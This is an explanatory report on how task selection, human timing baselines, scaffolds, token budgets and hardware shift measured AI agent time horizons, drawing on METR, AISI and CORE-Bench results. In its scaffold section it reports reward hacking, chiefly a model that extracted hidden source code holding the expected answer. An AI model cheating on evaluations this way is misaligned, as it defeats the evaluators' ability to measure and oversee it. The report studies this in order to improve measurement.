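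Changing the mix of tasks can change the measured growth rate. For its January 2026 revision, METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring programs had errors or agents could easily pass by cheating. The time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but attributes only a small share of the difference to the new software. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. A forecaster comparing the two doubling times could easily mistake the change for faster progress.

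### Fourteen tasks

During 2025 the best agents' horizons passed through the range from one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original suite fell in that range. HCAST's published descriptions show that most tasks of about this length are cybersecurity contests and machine learning exercises, which AI companies also train for. A company could raise its agents' horizons by training on similar exercises, intentionally or not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none of the six between two and four hours, and its horizon was 59 minutes.

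A simplified calculation gives a sense of the leverage. Suppose all 14 tasks take people two hours, they alone determine the horizon, and success follows the curve h / (h + t) from the earlier example. Solving that for the horizon gives h = t × p / (1 − p), where p is the share of tasks the agent passes:

- 7 of 14 passed: h = 2 × 7/7 = 2 hours
- 8 of 14 passed: h = 2 × 8/6 ≈ 2.7 hours
- 9 of 14 passed: h = 2 × 9/5 = 3.6 hours

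Two more passes nearly double the horizon, equivalent to about six months of progress at the 2025 rate. The effect is smaller in METR's actual fit, which also includes shorter and longer tasks.

METR staff members replied in the comments, speaking for themselves. One disputed the post's further claim that choosing a logistic curve makes an exponential trend almost inevitable. The researcher said other curves also give an exponential trend, because the suite's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. There was little dispute about the main point. A co-author of the 2025 paper listed the limited number and range of tasks among the main reasons people misread time horizons. In a later note on the metric's limits, METR (2026) conceded that the set of tasks the suite is meant to represent is not well defined.

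The small sample is a serious reason not to read much into one model's horizon, but it matters less for a trend over six years and many task lengths. METR's revision added long tasks, which lowered the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. More tasks cannot remove the overlap with what companies train for, though. Such training makes a model better at those tasks without any change in tools, but the gain may not extend to other work.

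### A provenance record

A suite's author can make most of these problems visible by recording where each task came from and what came with it. In its specification guide, METR already asks authors to list the local and external resources, the prompt and the scoring method. Its task template adds a documented trial by a second person and a warning to keep the code in a private repository.

*AgentSeal*, an audit of 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, found that 12 overlapped directly with a known collection of training code and 234 had public copies of unknown date. The audit reports the two counts separately because a copy of unknown date does not prove that any model trained on it. A record's entries on public copies should keep them separate too.

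The record below is for an invented task of the kind in the earlier PDF example.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Copy the tables from 40 PDF reports into one spreadsheet |
| Author and date | Outside contractor, November 2025 |
| Source material | Reports generated by the author's own script; no public original |
| Public copies | None of the problem or solution; last search January 5, 2026 |
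| Training cutoff | Models with data ending before November 2025 cannot have seen the task |
| Answers on the machine | No Git history; generating script deleted, because it contains the correct tables |
| Help supplied | One report with its correct table; scoring tests hidden |
| Libraries and internet | Standard Python only; internet off. Existing PDF libraries would do most of the work |
| Scoring | Program compares cells; pass at 95% correct |
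| Trial runs | One person; one model in a command-line scaffold. Time limit raised after the model ran out of time |
| Changes since first use | August 2026: PDF library installed. Earlier scores not comparable |

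## Timing people: which tools the human baseline had

The PDF tasks kept their old lengths after the library became available, because those lengths are the times people needed without it. A two-hour horizon means two hours of work by a particular kind of person with particular tools, which can go out of date.

### How METR times people

METR's contractors work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gives them the same instructions and affordances as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues write that people attempting HCAST tasks worked on the same software platform as the agents, while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other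 people's times.

METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful human times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary mean would be two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because human times spread roughly evenly around it on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicts agents' success better than the ordinary mean.

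METR had no usable timings for 21 HCAST tasks in the 2025 study, so its researchers estimated the lengths from similar tasks or from trial runs under looser conditions. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in the revised suite have an expert's estimate instead of measured times. Most of the times in the November 2026 suite are estimates.

An expert who estimates that a task would take 40 hours may be picturing a programmer with an AI assistant or one without, so the estimate alone doesn't show which tools the programmer would have.

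### What people were allowed to use

METR restricted people's use of AI on HCAST tasks and threw out attempts that broke the rule. Some of these tasks, such as looking up facts on Wikipedia, require the internet, so people must have had internet access for at least those tasks.

RE-Bench was different because people had AI tools. An agent gets credit for an eight-hour task only if it matches those people's average score, so the tools raised the pass mark instead of shortening the task.

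The same tools or documentation can also save people and agents different amounts of time. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. Models usually don't need such reminders, so a better manual would probably speed up a person more than an agent.

Knowing the project can matter even more. On a handful of issues from METR's private code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

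### When a library halves the job

Suppose a job takes people eight hours, most of it spent writing code to read an unusual file format. Someone then releases a library that reads the format, and people finish in four. An agent that completes the job passes either way, but it gets credit for an eight-hour task under the old timing and a four-hour task if people are timed again with the library.

The same thing can happen to a whole suite. In the PDF example, the August agent had a horizon of 120 minutes. If the developer times people again with the PDF library and every task takes half as long, the same passes give a horizon of 60 minutes, which is exactly where the agent stood in January. If people need only a third of the old time, the horizon drops to 40 minutes, even though the agent passes more tasks than it did in January. When people become r times faster at every task,

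updated horizon = frozen horizon / r

A frozen baseline keeps the original human times, much as economists state national income in the prices of one fixed year. The curve shows how much work agents can do, measured in the hours a professional would need with the tools available when the baseline was set. If the agents later get new libraries, the work those libraries do also counts as the agents' work.

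Re-timing people with current tools cancels out any help those tools give to people and agents equally. The autonomy curve then compares agents with people working today, which is the comparison an employer choosing between them needs. But it measures model progress poorly, because a flat stretch could mean either that models stopped improving or that people sped up as fast as agents did.

Updating the human baseline becomes circular once the people being timed may use AI. A contractor who hands the whole job to an agent needs only the time to write the request and check the result, so each better model shortens the human times that researchers use to measure it.

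The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes labeling each task with a fixed estimate of unaugmented human time and also timing people who use current AI tools. For example, it rates a basic JavaScript interpreter at 80 hours of "2022-unaugmented-human work", and researchers would then time people building it with the latest coding agent. The ratio of the two times shows how much AI speeds people up. The post estimates a cost of around $10,000 per new model for 50 tasks that take an hour each.

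The label is getting harder to check, because fewer developers will work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe a METR experiment that began in August 2025 and compared work with and without AI. Many more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to give up AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. The times recorded for work with AI were also unreliable when developers ran several agents at once.

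### How fast the human yardstick can move

Letting people use AI in early 2025 might not have shortened the human baseline times. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier METR study, with data from February to June 2025, in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower.

By late 2026, even the choice of AI model made a large difference to how fast people worked. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data). The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

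Random assignment prevents stronger engineers from choosing the newer model. But both groups had AI, so the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain from having AI at all. It covers one task and one pair of models, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its research posts. The 1.8 is a rough figure and may not hold for other work, since a script's running time is easy to measure and agents do best on work with clear feedback.

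The two models came out about four months apart. If human times on a whole suite fell by a factor of 1.8 every four months, people would double their speed about 2.5 times a year. At the latest reported pace, horizons on the frozen baseline double about 3.3 times a year, or every 3.6 months. If the people in the baseline could always use the newest AI, the horizon would double only 0.8 times a year (3.3 minus 2.5), or every 15 months. One pilot cannot establish such a rate, but a forecaster has to know which baseline a chart uses to interpret its slope.

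### Errors in level and errors in growth

Human times can also be wrong from the start. If every measured time is c times the true one, every horizon is also c times its true length, but the doubling time stays the same, as it does when a set-up helps all models equally. If contractors take twice as long as the professionals a reader has in mind, the reader can halve every horizon and keep the same doubling time.

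An error that grows with task length changes the slope. If a task's true length is t minutes and its measured length is t^k, a fitted horizon of h minutes becomes h^k. Its logarithm is k log h, which grows k times as fast, so the measured doubling time is the true one divided by k. With k = 1.1, a true doubling time of 207 days would be measured as 188 days, about 9% too short. The error on long tasks would be much larger, with a ten-hour task measured as 19 hours, though a one-minute task would be measured correctly.

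Aging human baseline times produce the same pattern if new libraries save proportionally more time on long projects than on short commands. The recorded times for long tasks then overstate what people would need today by the largest proportion.

Errors in the growth rate affect forecasts much more than errors in the horizon itself. Kwa and colleagues started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by another 4.8 years.

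Estimated task times can badly distort a slope, as SWE-bench Verified shows. METR's contractors attempted four tasks that the benchmark's annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes and two estimated at one to four hours. METR had converted these ranges to 3.9 and 120 minutes, but the contractors averaged 33 and 132. The estimates differ by a factor of 31 and the contractors' times by a factor of 4, which corresponds to k ≈ 2.5. With that k, the 143-day doubling time for 2024 models on METR's own suite would become about 58 days, and METR measured about 70 on SWE-bench Verified. Bad estimates could therefore explain the whole gap even if the models had not memorized any fixes, though six tasks are too few to rule memorization out.

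The likely biases in METR's own suite have opposite effects. People failed more than half of their attempts at many of the longest tasks, and METR counts only the successes. If the people who failed would have needed longer, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, k is below 1, and agents are improving faster than the chart shows. Random error has the opposite effect, since some tasks rank among the longest only because their recorded times were too high.

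ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 29, 2026, carried some of these errors through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the oldest models got the smallest increase and the newest got the largest, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling over the whole period.

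ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. METR does try to match contractors with suitable tasks, so the bias is plausible. Suppose the people on one-minute tasks were typical but those on eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as typical professionals. An eight-hour task would then appear to take four hours, k would be about 0.89, and a measured doubling time of 207 days would really be 184. This bias would make METR's measured trend too slow, so it could not have produced spurious growth.

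Failed attempts matter far more when they help define the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also fits a success curve to the human attempts and looks for the task length at which the agent's curve crosses it. By this measure horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. If the agent's curve has horizon h and steepness b, and the human curve has horizon g and steepness a, they cross where

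log t = (b log h − a log g) / (b − a)

When the human curve is three-quarters as steep as the agent's, each doubling of h raises the crossing point sixteenfold. The measure is also highly sensitive to people's tools, since a tool that doubled g would cut the crossing point to an eighth. The human curve is an unreliable reference too. The contractors' 50% horizon was only about 1.5 hours, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving to another task.

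### Where human time stops tracking difficulty

No single value of k fits the whole range of task lengths, because difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found it nearly flat. How people spend their time may help explain the flat stretch. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's recordings showed people spending 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. One task can therefore take people twice as long as another because its instructions are longer, without being any harder for a model.

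Allowing for the flat stretch substantially changed the horizons of six systems in the 2 to 15 minute range, and moved some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. Horizons still grew overall, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential. Their statistical model does not use release dates. They also scored each system's ability by which tasks it passed, without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's horizons. METR's line may therefore be a better guide to how ability on these tasks has grown than to how many hours of human work that ability corresponds to.

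The suite they analyzed has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond that. If 200-hour tasks are no harder than 50-hour ones, a small improvement in a model could quadruple its time horizon.

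## Setting up the agent: scaffold, budget and machine

After choosing the tasks and timing people on them, an evaluator has to decide which scaffold the model will run in, how many tokens it may use and what machine it will work on. Each choice can change the score of the same model on the same tasks. If evaluators give newer models better scaffolds, more tokens or better machines, any resulting gain in score looks like growth in the models' autonomy.

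### How the main scaffolds work

The simplest scaffold in wide use is ReAct ("reasoning and acting"). Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave Google's PaLM model three actions on Wikipedia: search for a page, find the next sentence containing a phrase, and finish with an answer. Between actions the model wrote "thoughts", such as which fact it still needed. The scaffold carried out each action, added the result to the text and prompted the model for the next step. Thoughts have no effect outside the text, but they stay in the model's input and can guide later steps. On two fact-finding benchmarks, adding thoughts raised scores by about two percentage points over actions alone.

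Long runs use many tokens because the scaffold sends the whole text again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the text is 200,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million tokens. Twice as many steps would use about four times as many tokens, unless the scaffold shortens the older text.

Triframe, which METR first developed for o1-preview, adds deliberation before each action through subagents, which are separate calls to the model with their own instructions. An adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. This can stop a bad command before it runs, but every step takes several calls to the model.

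The mini-SWE-agent scaffold gives the model little more than a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The model uses ordinary commands to search code, edit files and run tests.

Codex and Claude Code are products that OpenAI and Anthropic build around their own models. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents at any point to search code or plan the next steps. Both products' prompts are much longer than those in METR's scaffolds and include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

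People using these products usually check on the agent as it works, whereas METR's tasks run without anyone present. When METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, many runs ended with the agent offering further help, even though there was no user to respond. In one Claude Code run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each

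Evaluators can compare models by running them all in one plain scaffold. This gives no model an advantage from custom engineering, and other teams can easily rerun the test. Zhang and colleagues note that Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for this purpose. But in METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so using either scaffold alone would understate one model's performance.

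The alternative is to use the best scaffold for each model. Epoch AI argues that assessing frontier capabilities requires leading products such as Claude Code, although this makes results harder to reproduce. It also lets tuning effort grow with time, since nobody goes back to build a better scaffold for a model from 2023. (More engineering does not guarantee a better score, since METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex on its own tasks.)

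Testing models in both a common scaffold and the best scaffold shows how much the choice affects measured growth. Suppose horizons in the common scaffold double every seven months, which multiplies them by 3.3 in a year. If the ratio of the best-scaffold horizon to the common-scaffold horizon rises from 1.2 to 1.8 over the same year, the best-scaffold horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 × 1.5, or about 4.9, and doubles every 5.2 months. Tuning need not explain all of this difference of almost two months per doubling, because newer models may also be better at using an elaborate scaffold that has not changed.

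### How METR sets up a new model

As a compromise, METR uses a small development set to choose a scaffold for each new model (ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex) and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on a larger, separate test set, with six independent attempts at each task.

Keeping the development tasks separate from the test tasks guards against overfitting. If engineers adjusted the scaffold until the model passed the test tasks, the score would partly measure how well they had fitted the scaffold to those tasks. With separate sets, a change that helps on the development tasks raises the test score only if it also helps on tasks the scaffold wasn't tuned on. But engineers can still spend more time on one model than on another.

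After the runs, METR looks for cheating and checks whether the model had enough tokens. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because METR has to deal with faults in the set-up. When METR tested Claude Code and Codex, for example, the scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR had to score those runs again.

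Tasks can also require something the agent does not have. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found seven problematic tasks, which either assumed affordances the agent lacked or had ambiguous instructions. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon also rose by 28%, so these faults lowered both results without changing the measured growth from one model to the other.

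The wording of a scaffold's prompts may affect a model's measured horizon by making the model more or less likely to cheat. METR (2026) found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in its ReAct scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, which is its standard method, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it discarded those attempts. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It believes that scaffold prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so changing either could shift the horizon even if the model's skill stayed the same.

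### When tasks and software change together

Scaffolds have to change over time because models change in what they can accept. Today's scaffolds require a model to request tools in a set format, which GPT-2 and GPT-3 never learned. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 because they would have needed significant changes to the tool-calling scaffold. It left out other models because they were no longer available or had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series.

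To fit a trend starting in 2019, METR combined the old results for the three early models with the new results for later ones. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before the revision. Both trends use the same three early points, so their agreement is not evidence that those points are right. But only a large error in them would change the doubling time much. In the original study, the time horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is 11.7 doublings. If a better scaffold had doubled GPT-2's horizon, 10.7 doublings would remain, and a doubling time calculated from those two models would be only 9% longer.

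The revision had a larger effect on recent growth. The doubling time fell by about a fifth for models released since 2023 and by a similar share for those released since 2024, from 109 to 89 days. The old and new trend lines do not use exactly the same models. When METR changed the tasks, it also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

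For three models, METR published horizons for all four combinations of tasks and software:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly moved. For o3, changing the tasks and the software together added 25 minutes, but the share due to the tasks depends on which change is calculated first. If the tasks change first, they add 22 minutes and the software adds 3. If the software changes first, it removes 16 minutes and the tasks add 41. Chance may explain part of this, since the confidence intervals are wide.

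On the new tasks, the table supports METR's view that the software mattered little. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, which METR takes as evidence that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. Newer models' scores did not drop in the same way, so the move to Inspect made growth look faster. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 were 5.0 doublings apart in Vivaria and 5.5 in Inspect. The move alone would cut a doubling time based on these two models by about 9%, which is not negligible compared with the total fall of a fifth.

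The table leaves out GPT-5 and the two GPT-4 versions, which account for much of the change in the trend. METR ran the older GPT-4 version on the new tasks in Vivaria before the model was retired, so the software cannot have caused its 35% fall. METR published no comparison of the two programs for the other GPT-4 version or for GPT-5, so nobody can separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software for those models.

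### Token budgets

A token budget is an affordance too, because an agent with more tokens can try more approaches and check more of its work. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a cybersecurity task. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A 50-million-token attempt cost about $10 on average, so the main expense is repeating many tasks many times.

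Models released since November 2025 gained more from large token budgets than older models did, so measurements at a fixed budget can understate growth. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the size of this effect on cybersecurity tasks, using the 80% horizon. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated, also at 2.5 million tokens, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would shorten that to 2.9 months.

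The token budget affects the slope of the growth trend because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for a week of work. A small budget cuts off the longest attempts first, which lowers the scores of new models that could have finished those tasks but not of old models that would have failed them anyway.

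It would be wrong to apply the 60% to METR's trend, because software tasks behave differently at the budgets evaluators now use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. Every model used the same ReAct-style scaffold, which replaced older text with a summary when the input grew past 130,000 tokens. Going beyond the usual published budget added these average gains:

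| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

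AISI also reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The results are compatible, because most of that gain comes before the upper end of the usual range. A software benchmark with a limit of 1 million tokens would thus understate what recent models can do, but simply raising a limit of 16 million would add little.

METR's own checks also suggest that larger token budgets add little. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5 up to 16 million and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million. METR doubled the budget between the two OpenAI models because OpenAI's interface for the later one could not return several replies to one request, so the scaffold used more tokens for each action. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times its usual budget in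 Claude Code, the model's time horizon barely changed. These checks cover only models from 2025, though, and models that can work for a week will need larger budgets.

The number of retries can affect a score more than the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and gave it credit if any of them was right. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average score rose by 14.4 points between the first submission and the last useful one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 when the scaffold told it whether each answer was correct. Few real jobs provide such a reliable check on each answer, so scores obtained with unlimited retries and feedback come from a much more helpful setting than most agents will work in.

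McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models by testing them all over the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve of score against budget. Readers can then compare two models at a budget close to their own use and see whether either score was still rising when the test stopped.

### Memory, processors and time

Agents also need a machine that can run what they write. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic used the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks with six resource settings, from stopping a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount to having no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest setting.

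Giving agents up to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Failures caused by the machine fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate did not change significantly, because most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct answer. Beyond that point, machine failures fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because agents began to solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

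A machine's memory can determine whether an agent can use a library. One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing Python's standard data science libraries, which works when memory is generous. Under a tight limit, the machine runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with what Python already includes, and can pass in either setting. A test with little memory therefore favors models that need fewer libraries, even if every model is allowed to install them.

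The effect is smaller on less demanding tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match. Hardware differences are a serious problem for ranking two rival models, but a 6-point gap is small compared with the growth in METR's series since 2019. Hardware could distort that trend only if evaluators kept giving newer models more computing resources.

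Time limits have a similar effect, which also depends on how fast the model's provider responds, because an agent that gets slower replies completes fewer steps before time runs out. Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the replies, although it has not measured this formally.

Repairing a benchmark can change scores by more than either kind of limit does. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, and scores rose most on tasks that agents had failed because of outdated software, mismatched resources or unclear instructions. Snorkel AI compared the same pairs of model and scaffold on the old and new versions, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, at 12.1 points. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set new resource limits and gave every task a limit of eight hours, which frontier models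 rarely or never exceed.

The environment also includes the agent's starting position and any opposition it faces. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no defenders were active and that a set-up error gave a head start.

### The record to publish with a score

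Readers can allow for these differences only if evaluators publish them. The record below is for the invented PDF example, in which a horizon doubled between January and August.

| Entry | January run | August run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 1.0, high reasoning effort | 1.1 (same weights), high reasoning effort |
| Scaffold version | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Tools | Command line | Command line, single-line editor |
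| Packages | Standard Python | Standard Python, PDF library |
| Network | Off | Off |
| Budget per attempt | 5 million tokens, 4 hours | Same |
| Hardware | 4 processors; 8 GB of memory guaranteed, 24 GB maximum | Same |
| Retries | One submission, no feedback | Same |
| Runs | All 90 tasks, 3 attempts each | Same |

The record should include reasoning effort because, as Epoch AI notes, some scaffolds set or adjust it in ways that an evaluator cannot correct. The hardware entry gives two memory figures because Anthropic recommends a guaranteed amount and a separate, higher limit, so that a brief spike in memory use does not end the attempt. The record should also list the tasks run, because evaluators sometimes skip a few. For example, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems.

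Knowing how many times an agent attempted each task helps readers judge how much of a difference in scores is chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt was used. A gain of two or three points from a single round of testing may therefore be noise.

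Benchmarks need version numbers for the same reason. Terminal-Bench now raises the first digit of its version number whenever the tasks, tools or resources change, so users know to run every model again. When the scoring program changes, it raises the second digit, and evaluators only need to rescore the old runs.

Zhang and colleagues argue in their May 2026 position paper that disclosure should be mandatory. Without it, they say, comparisons between papers are unreliable, other teams can't reproduce a score, and funders may credit a model with gains that came from the scaffold. They propose a "Harness Card" that covers execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. The card includes time limits and network access but does not explicitly list memory, processors or installed packages, which are worth adding.

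One objection is that stronger models will soon manage their own work and make the scaffold irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues reply that developers have kept redesigning their scaffolds as models improved, rather than removing them. Others would prefer a single standard scaffold to more documentation. Zhang and colleagues accept that approach for comparing models but still want the scaffold's settings published. They also doubt that all companies will adopt the same scaffold, since scaffolds are part of what they sell.

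Companies may also refuse to publish prompts that took months to write, but the table does not require them to. A version number, a tool list and a package list are enough to show that the August run had help the January run lacked, although they would not let an outsider rebuild the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues concede that a company could also try many scaffolds and disclose only the one with the best score, which is a harder problem. The record could include the number of scaffolds the company tried, but outsiders could not easily check it.

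## Running the same models in different scaffolds

A published record shows which help an agent had, but not how much that help improved its performance. To measure the effect of a whole scaffold, researchers run the same model in two scaffolds on the same tasks and compare the scores. A crossed design extends this to several models, running each one in every scaffold.

### What a crossed design adds

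CORE-Bench Hard is a benchmark of 45 tasks in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team that runs the benchmark, compares the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Claude Code. The scores for two of the models make up the smallest possible crossed design:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
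|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scores 9 points lower than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent but 36 points higher in Claude Code. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code happens to change the scores by the same amounts, lowering Opus 4.1's by 9 points and raising Opus 4.5's by 36. Averaged across the two scaffolds, Opus 4.5 scores 13.5 points higher, but this average describes neither scaffold. The gap between the models changes by 45 points from one scaffold to the other. This change is the interaction between model and scaffold, and researchers need all four scores to see it.

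A leaderboard might list only the better score for each model, 51% and 78%. The newer model would then seem to add 27 points, and readers could not tell how much of that gain came from the change of scaffold.

Even leaderboards designed for such comparisons have gaps. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes HAL, a shared system for testing agents, and 21,730 runs on it with nine models and nine benchmarks. HAL has since grown, but many combinations are still missing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 models and 2 scaffolds on HAL's programming contest benchmark, USACO. The data contain 14 of the 26 possible pairs of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds.

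Companies that submit their own results also choose the scaffold and can tune it first. Terminal-Bench 2.0 limits this a little by requiring five attempts at each task and forbidding changes to the time and memory limits. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports large gaps between Terminal-Bench 2.0 entries that use the same model, but treats them as observational evidence. Such entries may also differ in how much they were tuned, and a strong model may appear mostly in strong scaffolds.

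### Where the scaffold made a large difference

Opus 4.5 scored 78% in Claude Code and 42% in the other scaffold, both under the original automatic grading, so grading errors do not explain the gap. The CORE-Bench team later checked the Claude Code answers by hand. It accepted eight that the program had wrongly rejected, and removed a task that nobody can reproduce any more because its dataset has disappeared from the web. These changes raised the score to 95%. Comparing 95% with 42% would attribute 17 points to the scaffold that came from the changes in grading.

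Chance is an unlikely explanation too. The two scores correspond to 19 of 45 tasks in CORE-Agent and 35 in Claude Code. Even if CORE-Agent had passed all ten tasks that failed in Claude Code, 26 tasks would have passed only in Claude Code and ten only in CORE-Agent. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. The Claude Code run was also cheaper. HAL's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* list $87 for that run and $169 for the one in CORE-Agent, before any discount for reused text.

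The team was not sure what caused the jump. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 also did better in Claude Code, by 14 and 18 points. If the instructions were the cause, the old scaffold was hiding real progress.

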